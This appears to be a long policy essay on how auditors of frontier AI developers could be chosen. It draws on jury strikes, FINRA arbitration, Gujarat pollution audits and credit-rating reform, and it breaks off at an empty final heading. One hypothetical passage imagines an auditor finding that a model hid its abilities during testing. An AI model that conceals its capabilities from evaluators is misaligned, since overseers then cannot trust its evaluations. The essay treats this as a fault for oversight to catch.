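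The main complaint was that defendants on trial together pooled their strikes. An early example is the trial of the Mangrove Nine, black activists charged after a protest in London. According to 6KBW, a barristers' chambers, the nine each used all seven of their strikes, removing 63 people to try to get as many black jurors as possible. Two of the 12 jurors chosen were black. Whether people see this as rigging the jury or correcting it depends largely on what they think of the original list.

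When the House of Lords debated abolition in 1987, Lord Denning connected the old right with the death penalty, which no longer applied. Lord Roskill said that strikes had once been necessary because the Stuart kings and their law officers packed juries. This implied that fair random selection had made strikes unnecessary. The history is a little too simple, since strikes do little against a thoroughly packed list, but the conclusion may still be right.

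There was little evidence that defendants were abusing their strikes. The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites research from the time suggesting that defendants used strikes sparingly and that the strikes had little effect on verdicts. If so, abolishing them did little good or harm. In a study for a Royal Commission in 1993, 56 percent of defence barristers wanted strikes back, while 56 percent of prosecuting barristers and 82 percent of judges did not. A review in 2001 led to no change in the law.

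Abolition was also one-sided, because the prosecution kept its power to make a juror "stand by", which excludes the juror without a stated reason. The Attorney General's guidelines, announced in Hansard (1988), limited this power to manifestly unsuitable jurors, if the defence agreed, and to certain terrorist or security cases, on the Attorney General's personal authority.

Ireland's *Juries Act 1976*, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text, still gives each side seven strikes without reasons (peremptory challenges). The US Supreme Court banned strikes based on race in 1986 and on sex in 1994, but the ban is hard to enforce because a lawyer can usually think of another explanation for a strike. In 2021 Arizona's highest court ordered an end to peremptory challenges.

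### The arguments applied to auditors

The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended that the state keep strikes but cut a lone defendant's from six to three, mainly because a defendant with six could distort the make-up of a jury, for instance by striking only women. It also objected that strikes keep citizens from serving and can rest on stereotypes, since lawyers in Victoria may have only a person's name or number, their occupation and a glimpse of their face to go on. Jacqueline Horan, who studies juries, calls the lawyers' choices "guesswork", and research has found no reliable link between such characteristics and verdicts.

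Striking auditors would involve much less guesswork than striking jurors, because auditors have published reports, known methods and a record with other developers. But guesswork makes strikes fairly harmless, since a defence lawyer who strikes an accountant may be removing a juror who would have acquitted. A developer that strikes the auditor who found the most faults at its rivals can be fairly sure it is removing a strict one. Better information would make strikes more rational, but also more effective at keeping strict auditors away.

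A strike could also undo a protection in the rules on objections for cause. If those rules say that a developer may not remove an auditor for harsh findings, the developer can strike the auditor instead. Nobody could stop this without demanding a reason. The Victorian Law Reform Commission rejected a ban on discriminatory strikes because it reasoned that having to give reasons would make strikes close to challenges for cause.

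There is still a case for strikes. Defence lawyers told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that choosing whom to remove was one of the few things an accused person controlled in a trial, and that it made the result easier to accept, though many admitted that the control was partly an illusion. Developers are not in a defendant's frightening position, but their acceptance matters in practice because an auditor depends on the developer's staff for records and explanations. A company that had struck the auditor it most distrusted would have less excuse for obstructing the one that remained.

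Strikes are also quick. Judges and lawyers in Victoria valued them as a way to remove a juror who had glared at the accused, when proving bias would have been slow, embarrassing and probably impossible. Striking an auditor likewise takes a minute, whereas an objection might take a month and fail.

Whether this is worth the loss of the strictest auditors depends partly on how long faults last. Suppose a developer gets a newly drawn auditor every year for five years. Without strikes, it has a 41 percent chance of facing an auditor from the strictest tenth of the register at least once. With one strike a side the chance is 13 percent, and with three it is about 1 percent. If a serious fault tends to stay in the developer's practices for years, one very strict audit may be enough to expose it, and the prospect of such an audit gives the developer a reason to look for the fault first. That is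 one argument for a plain lottery. If the danger comes from a model that the developer will release next month, avoiding a very lenient auditor this year matters more, and strikes help with that.

All of this assumes that the two sides make equal numbers of strikes, which they do not in Victoria's criminal courts. Defendants there made 2,405 strikes in 2012–13 and prosecutors made 76, because prosecutors have their own guidelines against seeking a favourable jury. In Victoria's civil courts, each party strikes three names from a written list, so a plaintiff facing two separately represented defendants has three strikes against their six.

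The effect on an audit is easy to calculate. If the developer's side has *d* strikes, the opposing side has *p*, and the ballot draws *d* + *p* + 1 names from the even scale, the expected strictness of the remaining auditor is

(*p* + 1) / (*d* + *p* + 2).

With three strikes each, this is 0.5. It falls to 0.36 with six strikes against three, as might happen if a developer and its largest investor counted as separate parties. If the developer used three strikes and nobody else used any, it would be 0.2, so the audit would be far more lenient than one by an auditor picked at random.

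## Who would strike against the developer

A trial has two opposing parties, so each side could strike names from a struck jury's list. In an AI audit, the developer is the only party. A dangerous model might harm millions of people, but few of them know that an audit is under way, and none has much reason to study a list of auditors, so somebody would have to strike on their behalf.

### Jurors hear evidence, auditors have to find it

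In a trial, each side looks for evidence and attacks the other's, while the jury listens. A juror who leans towards the defendant still hears the prosecutor's whole case. An auditor decides which records to request, whom to interview and when to stop, and often nobody else present wants it to continue.

Suppose 2 of a developer's 100 test records reveal a serious fault. An auditor who reads 20 of the 100 at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing at least one of the two, while one who reads 60 has an 84 percent chance. Either could miss both and truthfully report finding nothing. In court, an opposing lawyer would ask about the unread records.

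The choice of auditor therefore probably matters more than the choice of juror, and a bad choice is harder to notice afterwards. It is also less clear what the party striking against the developer should want. A plaintiff can tell a lawyer what to aim for, but a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic model and a bank worried about cyberattacks could reasonably prefer different auditors.

### When only the developer knows the auditors

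When both sides know the auditors equally well, the auditor of median strictness on the list gets the job. Now suppose the opposing striker cannot tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, and strictness is again spread evenly from 0 to 1.

With three names and one strike a side, the developer strikes the strictest. The other two have expected strictness of 0.25 and 0.5. The opposing striker removes one of them at random, so the expected strictness of the audit is 0.375, down from 0.5. With seven names and three strikes a side, the developer leaves four names, at 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 on average, and random strikes bring the expected result down to 0.3125. For *s* strikes a side, it is

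(*s* + 2) / (4(*s* + 1)),

which falls towards 0.25 as *s* grows. More strikes make the imbalance worse.

| Strikes a side | Names on the list | Opponent knows the auditors | Opponent strikes at random | Opponent secretly favours the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |

If the opponent strikes at random, the result is the same as if an official drew lots among the names the developer left. An opponent who secretly favours the developer is much worse, because that opponent will strike the strictest auditors still on the list.

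Most real opponents would know something. Suppose that in the three-name case the opposing striker correctly picks out the more lenient of the two remaining auditors three times in four. Expected strictness then rises to about 0.44. But strikes are mainly useful for avoiding very lenient auditors, and here the striker needs to be fairly good. It has to be right about 70 percent of the time just to match a plain lottery's 10 percent chance of an auditor from the most lenient tenth. (This assumes that extreme cases are no easier to spot than close ones. If they are easier, a less skilled striker would do.)

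### Brokers and their customers

The best evidence on unequal strikes comes from disputes between American brokerage firms and their customers. Nearly all brokerage contracts require arbitration of these disputes instead of a court case. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, runs the arbitration system and keeps a roster of about 8,100 arbitrators.

Under FINRA's current selection rules (FINRA, 2026), claims above $100,000 normally go to three arbitrators, and a computer draws three lists of candidates at random. One list has ten people qualified to chair a panel, another has 15 "public" arbitrators, who have no disqualifying ties to the financial industry, and the third has ten "non-public" arbitrators, who do have such ties. The software and FINRA's staff remove anyone with a conflict of interest and draw replacements.

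Each separately represented party may then strike up to four of the ten potential chairs, six of the 15 public arbitrators and all ten of the non-public ones, without giving reasons. A customer can therefore keep industry insiders off the panel. The parties rank the remaining names, and FINRA appoints the panel from the combined rankings. To remove someone for cause, a party must point to an interest or bias that is "definite and capable of reasonable demonstration".

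The sides are unequal because a large firm takes part in choosing arbitrators repeatedly, while most customers do it once. Some firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 customer cases from 1998 to 2019, with a median claim of $240,000 and an average of about $760,000. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others working in the same place at the same time, after allowing for the type of complaint, the financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

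For 536 cases they also had the full lists of names the parties had chosen from. Arbitrators on those lists who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. If both sides had struck equally well, leaning towards the industry should not have improved an arbitrator's chances.

Knowledge helped customers too. Customers whose lawyers belonged to PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators in cases where the customer had no lawyer. For trusts, which are presumably more sophisticated than the average customer, the difference was about 6 points.

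A rule change in 2007 provides a further test. Before then, each side could strike as many names as it liked, but afterwards it could strike only four per list. If firms gained from striking better, the limit should have reduced their advantage, which did fall by more than half.

### What the imbalance cost customers

Egan and colleagues then built a model to estimate what would happen under other rules. In the model, firms know how each arbitrator leans, while customers strike at random. Arbitrators earn money only when they are chosen, so they shade their awards towards firms, which can recognise a friendly arbitrator, although they dislike departing from what they think is fair.

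On average, customers received 53 percent of what they claimed. The model predicts they would have received 61 percent if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator, a difference of about $60,000 on the average claim. About 60 percent of the loss came from firms striking arbitrators more effectively than customers did, and the other 40 percent came from arbitrators lowering their awards to get chosen.

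Most of the loss came from the largest awards. With no party input, the 90th-percentile award would rise from 73 to 89 percent of the claim, while the 10th-percentile award would barely change. The effect would probably be similar with auditors, since a developer that strikes better than its opponent mostly removes the severe audits.

An excellent lawyer hired by one customer could strike arbitrators as skillfully as the firm does, but the arbitrators on the list would still have spent years adjusting to firms' preferences. If every customer were that well informed, the average award would be about 60 percent, and awards would vary much less than under random appointment. An expert who struck against AI developers in only a few audits would therefore do much less good than one who did so in all of them.

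In the model, changes that look helpful to customers often hurt them:

| Change to the rules | Effect on the average award, in percentage points of the claim |
|---|---|
| Raise strikes from four to six, with ten names | −6 |
| Lengthen the list from 10 names to 15, with four strikes | +3.7 |
| Do both, as FINRA did with its public list in 2017 | −0.7 |
| Double arbitrators' fees | −6 |

Longer lists help because each side can remove a smaller share of the names. Higher fees hurt because they give arbitrators more reason to please the more attentive side. Egan and colleagues suggest limiting both sides' influence over who decides the case and making arbitrators' pay depend less on being chosen.

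### How far to trust the numbers

Some arbitrators may look stingy only because firms choose them for weak claims. Comparing arbitrators within each of the 536 complete lists largely addresses this, because everyone on a list was available for the same case. Egan and colleagues also got similar results using the distance between an arbitrator's home and the hearing, which affects who serves but has little to do with the merits of a claim.

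The size of the effect is less certain. The 50 percent figure comes from arbitrators with at least five awards in the data, whose leanings are easier to measure. Across the full sample, where the lists are mostly unknown, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry served only 8.5 percent more often.

Arbitrators' identities may also explain less of the variation in awards than they first appear to. Adding them to the statistical model raises the share it explains from 19 to 55 percent. But when Egan and colleagues shuffled the arbitrators among cases at random, the share was 37 percent, so about half of the increase came from fitting noise. They correct for this noise in the 14-point estimate.

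The finding that firms strike better than customers is much more secure than the $60,000 estimate of the resulting loss, which depends more on assumptions. The estimate may overstate the loss because it treats every customer as striking blindly, although the study finds that customers with specialist lawyers do better. It also uses the rise in awards after 2007 to estimate how readily arbitrators trade fairness for fees, but the financial crisis began at about the same time. Egan and colleagues tried fees and fairness in different proportions and reached similar conclusions.

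The problem could be better or worse with AI auditors than with arbitrators. Arbitrators differ a good deal even though they hear both sides, and auditors could differ more because they also choose what evidence to gather. But a brokerage firm can learn from thousands of published awards, while a developer would have only a few confidential audits. Its best information would be about auditors it had hired before or whose staff it knew.

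### FINRA's later changes

Since January 2026, FINRA's written rules have included two practices it already followed to help parties learn about arbitrators (FINRA, *Arbitrator List Selection Process*, 2025). Parties receive a report on each arbitrator's full employment history, not only the last ten years. They can also send an arbitrator questions without revealing who is asking, unless the other side objects. Anonymous questions would be useful in choosing auditors too, because a striker could ask about an auditor's ties without offending it.

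But information helps only people who have time to use it. Egan and colleagues point out that customers already receive a list of each arbitrator's past cases and could in principle repeat the whole study, but think it unlikely that anyone does.

In August 2026 FINRA proposed giving the parties more say. When too few names remain after the strikes, FINRA can appoint an arbitrator at random, whom the parties may remove only for cause. The parties dislike this, so FINRA wants to send them a new list to strike and rank instead. Only 342 of the 30,395 appointments in cases filed and closed between 2020 and 2025 were made this way, so the change would have a small effect. It would, however, move away from what Egan and colleagues recommend.

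FINRA's filing also notes that a side with several separately represented parties gets several sets of strikes, which may increase its influence. For replacement arbitrators, it proposes that each side as a whole get two strikes on a list of five names or one on a list of three. An audit law should likewise give a developer and its investors one set of strikes between them.

PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, has also complained about how FINRA manages its list of arbitrators. In January, PIABA (2026) objected that FINRA had considered arbitrators' earlier cases or awards when deciding whether to remove them for cause. In May 2026 it added that FINRA had narrowed the pool of eligible arbitrators without meaningful notice or a chance to comment. PIABA is not neutral, since its members want arbitrators who favour investors. But its complaints show why the opposing striker also needs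 a say in the rules for the register, because striking names cannot put strict auditors back on the list once they have been removed.

### Where FINRA dropped strikes altogether

FINRA has dealt with one kind of case in which the two sides aren't really opposed. A broker who wants to erase a customer's complaint from the public record can bring a claim against the firm where he worked at the time. The firm may be happy to see the complaint erased too. If the two sides strike names together, they can choose a panel that will agree to erase it.

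FINRA reasoned that in ordinary cases the parties' opposing interests limit how much either can influence the choice of arbitrator. It considered these requests "less likely to be adversarial in nature" (Federal Register, 2023), and the SEC approved a different procedure for them.

FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information* (2023) sets out the rules, in force since October 2023. A computer randomly picks three arbitrators from a special roster of people who have extra training and have completed at least four customer cases. The parties may not strike these arbitrators or agree to replace them, but either can still object for cause. A broker who withdraws an expungement request after seeing the panel cannot file it again, which prevents him from trying for a different panel.

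FINRA also brought in outsiders to argue the other side. It notifies state securities regulators, who may attend the hearing, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The customer who complained may also take part. The panel can erase the complaint only if all three arbitrators agree, and it must explain why in writing.

An AI audit resembles these requests more than it resembles an ordinary dispute between a customer and a broker. A law could likewise have the auditor drawn at random, give the developer no strikes, and let a public body propose tests and question the auditor's conclusions. That would also help with the unread records, which strikes do not address. But it depends on the public body taking part. State regulators are allowed to skip FINRA's hearings, and the panel is not allowed to give their absence any weight.

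### Who could strike for the public

**A regulator or attorney general** is the most natural choice, because some of these officials will receive audit reports anyway. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and medical software. They describe auditors chosen by the company they audit as "lenient for re-selection", and auditors appointed by a public body as having a reason to do good work if they want another appointment. These are idealised types based on earlier research, and the study did not measure how well each regime worked.

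Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models, and would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States could need hundreds of auditing staff. Striking names would take far fewer people. Stein and colleagues also find that agencies that examine complex products need mostly technical specialists, while agencies that oversee private auditors can rely more on generalists who assess the auditors and their procedures. A regulator that could not audit a frontier model itself might therefore still learn enough about the auditors to choose well which names to strike.

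The government's motives are less reliable. A regulator that approved last year's safety framework may not want an auditor who would show the approval was a mistake. An attorney general considering a lawsuit may want the auditor most likely to produce useful evidence. A government that buys a developer's models, or wants its data centres, may prefer a quick, favourable report.

People also move between policy research, government and AI developers. The notes to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's frontier AI law, list one author who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another author who has moved to California's emergency services office. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't prove anything about anyone's motives. But an official who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to strike the auditor it prefers.

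Equal strikes protect a developer from a hostile government much better than they protect the public from a friendly one. A government that wanted to punish a developer for political reasons would strike the most lenient auditors, but the developer would strike the strictest, so the median auditor would still do the audit. If the government wanted to reward the developer, both sides would strike strict auditors. With three names and one strike each, expected strictness would then fall to 0.25.

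A government could also strike an auditor for reasons unrelated to strictness, such as the auditor's criticism of the government's use of AI. Because the government wouldn't have to give reasons, this would be hard to prove. The problem would be worse if the official who made the strikes also kept the register, since an auditor who displeased that official could lose both the engagement and its place on the register. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would license auditors, so someone else should have the power to strike them.

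**An insurer** has money at stake and probably some experience of judging risk assessors. It would want an auditor who finds faults that could lead to claims. But it loses no more than the limit of its policy. If the limit is $500 million, a disaster that does $50 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $500 million. It therefore has little financial reason to care about the worst outcomes, which are the main concern of the frontier laws.

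After an accident, an insurer might prefer an auditor likely to find that the developer broke the policy's terms, because the insurer would then not have to pay. The developer also chooses its insurer and could look for one that would leave lenient auditors on the list. A developer with enough cash might buy no insurance.

**A public-interest group** is likely to be strongly motivated, and some groups know the auditors well. That familiarity is partly a problem, because people in AI safety organisations often know, fund or used to work with the people who run the auditors. A group might keep a friend's organisation on the list or strike a competitor for grants. A group concerned with privacy might strike differently from one concerned with biological weapons. Somebody would have to choose the group, and a developer could try to influence that choice or donate to the group afterwards. Full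 disclosure of funding would help, as would rotating the strikes among several groups, but rotation would leave each group with less of the experience that makes a striker useful.

**The developer's employees** know where the weak points are and how earlier auditors behaved on site, but they usually know much less about auditors who have never worked there. Many own shares in the company, so a damaging report could cost them a lot of money, and their managers decide on their promotions. A secret vote would protect individuals, but they would still have a financial interest in the result. Employees would be more useful as confidential sources for the opposing striker. They could say, for example, that the company's tests for deception are poor and that the auditor needs to understand them.

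**A rival developer** would probably be best at striking auditors, since the same auditors examine it too. It would also want a strict audit, at least if bad news for its competitor brings it customers. But it might prefer an auditor who causes delay to one who finds real dangers. It might also prefer an auditor it is close to, who might leak secrets.

Rivals also have interests in common. If each of five developers struck against another every year, all of them could gain by going easy on one another, even without discussing it. They might all strike any auditor that insisted on examining a model's inner workings, because each would expect to face that auditor soon. A public striker could still use what the developer's competitors know, provided those competitors had no strikes of their own.

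### Making the sides more equal

Public records of past audits would help an uninformed striker more than a developer that already knows the auditors. At a minimum, they should show who did each audit, what the auditor examined, what it found and whether serious faults were discovered later. A simple count of the faults each auditor found would be misleading, because an auditor that examined a careless developer would find more.

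There would also be very few records. With 12 auditors and five audits a year, the average auditor would take 12 years to complete five. Egan and colleagues had thousands of cases and still needed to correct their estimates for noise.

A quicker method would be to write one invented safety case a year with faults planted in it, give it to every auditor on the register, and publish their assessments. Egan and colleagues say the ideal comparison would have two arbitrators rule on identical cases, which real disputes never allow. Auditors might be stricter in the exercise than with a real client, but the results would still show both sides which auditors miss the planted faults.

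Somebody still has to read the records, which is the main argument for a full-time office that strikes for the public in every audit. With five audits a year and one strike in each, the office would make only five decisions a year, so each member of a staff of three could follow four of the 12 auditors closely. The office should be separate from the body that keeps the register. Its head should serve a fixed term and be barred from working for a developer for some time afterwards.

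Because this office would strike in every audit, auditors could no longer gain simply by pleasing developers, but they might try to please the office instead. If all 12 auditors were eligible and each developer drew three, an auditor would appear on a particular developer's list about once every four years, but the office would consider it more than once a year. Publishing the office's strikes after a few years would let outsiders see whether it repeatedly removed a critic or spared a friend.

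The simplest safeguard is to allow fewer strikes, which limits the damage if the office is ignorant or captured. If the office strikes at random, expected strictness falls by 0.125 with one strike a side and by 0.1875 with three, but doesn't fall at all with none. A law could therefore begin with a plain lottery and give each side one strike only after the office had shown, on the annual practice cases, that it could reliably recognise a lenient auditor.

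## Payment and the auditor's wish to be chosen again

A ballot takes this year's choice of auditor away from the developer. The auditor still has reasons to please the developer, which may pay the fee, offer other work, control the records the auditor needs, and strike the auditor's name the next time it comes up. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's results, but the ban does little to reduce the auditor's incentive to please the developer in the hope of being chosen again.

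### What a harsh report would cost the auditor

Suppose 12 auditors have equal chances of being appointed by five developers, each of which needs one audit a year. Each auditor can expect 5/12 of an appointment a year, or about one every two and a half years. If an auditor writes a harsh report and that developer strikes it from then on, it can expect 4/12 of an appointment a year, a loss of one-fifth. Under free choice, an auditor with only one client would lose all its appointments if that client dropped it.

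This protection disappears if all five developers share information and strike the same auditor. They would hardly need to conspire, because published audit reports would show them all which auditors had been harsh.

But developers have few strikes, and each will use them on the strictest auditors it sees. An auditor can therefore be strict without being struck as long as others are stricter, so each auditor has a reason to be slightly less strict than the strictest.

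How much this matters depends on how much an auditor cares about being right. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, by Alon Klement and Zvika Neeman, has a simple model of the trade-off for arbitrators. An impartial arbitrator values each correct decision at 1 and each fee at *b*, and may serve twice. Suppose that deciding the first case correctly lowers its chance of serving again by *d*. A second case would be worth 1 + *b*, so it will decide the first one wrongly if

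*d*(1 + *b*) > 1.

Applied to the 12 auditors, and counting only the following year, the model gives these results:

| Arrangement | Expected appointments lost by a harsh but correct report | Fee that would tempt the auditor to soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery, no strikes | 0 | None |
| One developer strikes it | 1/12 | More than 11 times the value of being right |
| All five developers strike it | 5/12 | More than 1.4 times |
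| Free choice, and its only client leaves | 1 | Any fee |

A developer that kept striking the auditor for five years would be more of a threat, because the auditor would lose as much as if all five developers had struck it for one year. A public office that made the opposing strikes in every audit could remove all 5/12 by itself in one year, so auditors would have more reason to fear the office than any single developer.

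Klement and Neeman also model ways of choosing arbitrators when some may favour plaintiffs and others defendants. Letting each side strike one of three names produces more correct decisions than a random draw, provided the sides cannot see past decisions. If they can, an impartial arbitrator suspected of favouring employers may try to dispel that suspicion by ruling against an employer that is in the right. Higher fees make this more common. An auditor founded by a developer's former staff might likewise exaggerate a fault, while one founded by campaigners might play one down. The effect should be weaker in auditing, because audit reports give reasons that those striking names can check, whereas the parties in the model see only who won.

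If every arbitrator may lean towards defendants and none towards plaintiffs, a reputation for impartiality makes an arbitrator less likely to be chosen, because the defendant will strike anyone known to be impartial. Strikes then improve on a random draw only if most of the arbitrators are fairly trustworthy and a few are very biased. A register made up mostly of auditors with industry ties would have the same problem.

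### Labour arbitrators who blend in

In American pay disputes, unions and employers have both had a say in choosing arbitrators for decades, so an arbitrator who clearly favours either side will find it hard to get more work. Ashenfelter (1987), in *Arbitrator Behavior*, argued that the usual selection process should make arbitrators' decisions "statistically exchangeable", which roughly means that replacing one arbitrator with another would not change the award either side should expect. He found that the evidence available at the time supported this. Marburger (2018), in *Examing arbitrator exchangeability in Major League Baseball*, says that arbitrators make decisions similar to other arbitrators' decisions because they want to be rehired.

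Some of the evidence is reassuring. Ashenfelter and Bloom's *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* studied pay disputes between police unions and public employers in New Jersey. Unions won a high proportion of the cases in which the arbitrator had to pick one side's final offer. The study still concluded that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards when they could set any award. Unions may have won more often because they made more modest offers, so a count of wins and losses is a poor measure of bias.

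Other evidence is less favorable to arbitrators. Bloom's *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* found that arbitrators who were free to set any award tended to split the difference between the two offers, with almost no sign that they systematically considered the facts. But much of the variation in awards remained unexplained, and more recent studies have found no general habit of splitting the difference. Awards may also fall halfway between the offers because each side bases its offer on the award it expects.

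Similar decisions are a sign of neutrality when the arbitrators have the same evidence and the usual answer is reasonable. If a union asks for 5 percent and the employer offers 3, an award of 4 may well be fair, and both sides benefit from knowing that any arbitrator would award about the same. Blending in is timid when an arbitrator has good reason to disagree with colleagues but gives the usual answer anyway.

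AI auditors would face that choice more often, because each decides what to examine and may find something the others would have missed. Suppose 11 of the 12 auditors would call a model's safeguards adequate, but the twelfth finds records showing that the model hid its abilities during testing. If the twelfth reports only "some concerns", its report will look like everyone else's and be wrong. A report halfway between "safe to release" and "unsafe" may also let a dangerous model through. The yearly practice case with planted faults would help distinguish neutral auditors from timid ones. Agreement among the auditors is a good sign if they have also found the faults.

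### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

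Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Certification and compulsory rotation had therefore not been enough to make audits reliable while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

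The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The researchers had raised the money, so the plants did not pay.
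- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning those auditors. The signs of cheating were clearest for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boilers. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had put nearly three-quarters of their readings just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

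| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings from 75 to 100 percent of the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| The same, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, and that the result did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme.

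About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers, which meant that an honest report put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times the limit.

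The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules strongly influenced it. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings nearly halves the effect, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues kept the extreme readings because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

Nobody knows how much difference random assignment made by itself. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so all the plants under the new rules got random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks together. The Gujarat experiment is therefore evidence for a lottery combined with independent pay and checking. It provides no direct evidence about a struck list, because no plant could strike an auditor.

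Two comparisons give weak evidence about the separate parts. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the previous trend. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check those reports too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

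Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. With higher pay but no checks, auditors could pocket the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks do less good while plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency remains valuable. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the work. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than under the old rules, but actually doing the measurements cost about 26,000 more, so honest auditors did not profit from the higher fee.

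This helps explain why higher fees look harmful in research on arbitrators but potentially useful in Gujarat. A higher fee gives an auditor more reason to please whoever can take its work away, which makes it more compliant if that is the developer and more careful if that is an official who acts on back-checks.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 firms worked at the study's plants, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it needed.

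### The American plan to assign credit raters

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest in a much larger market. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and a bank that packages mortgages or other loans into securities chooses and pays the agency that rates them. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the US Senate, Franken (2013) described how a bank that did not get the top rating from Moody's could go to Fitch or S&P. He quoted an email in which an S&P official planned to discuss changing the rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Many of these loan-backed securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

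Studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support the charge. One found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Another compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency probably had the most business at stake.

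In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed an amendment under which an independent body would choose the agency that gave each of these securities its first rating. Most of the body's board would represent investors, such as pension funds. The body would assign work according to each agency's capacity and expertise and, later, its record of accuracy. The Senate passed the amendment, with 11 Republicans voting for it.

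The version that became section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act was weaker. It required the SEC, the securities regulator, to study the idea and then set up a system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", according to an SEC release. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC could avoid the assignment system by finding that an alternative would serve the public better.

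The study, published in December 2012, compared an assignment system with more unsolicited ratings and new ways of paying agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, it recommended a roundtable as the next step. At the roundtable in May 2013, an S&P representative argued that government assignment could create uncertainty, slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. Two months later, Franken complained that the SEC had still not proposed any meaningful reform. The rules the SEC adopted in 2014, which the Federal Register summarises, tightened other requirements but did not create an assignment system.

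The idea failed largely because Congress left the decision to a regulator that could not decide, while powerful companies opposed it. The three biggest agencies, which issued about 91 percent of the ratings in this market, had the most to lose. The industry still opposed assignment years later. SFA (2021), a trade body for the businesses that create and trade these securities, objected that assignment would replace one conflict of interest with another, reduce competition and the quality of service, and let a small board influence what companies pay to borrow.

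A lottery would answer part of this, because no board would decide who got each job. The worry about service is more serious, since an agency that gets work by lot has less reason to be quick or helpful. AI developers would probably make the same complaint when an audit might delay a release. A legislature that wanted AI auditors assigned by lot would do better to require it in the law than to leave the choice to a later study.

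The SEC had a programme to encourage unsolicited ratings, which it hoped would keep agencies honest in the ratings they were paid for. By the time of the SEC's study, the programme had produced only one or two unsolicited ratings. Agencies had better uses for their staff, and one SEC commissioner pointed out that publishing an unsolicited negative rating might not help an agency win business. Second opinions on AI audits are also unlikely to appear unless someone orders and pays for them.

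### Fee pools and back-checks for AI auditors

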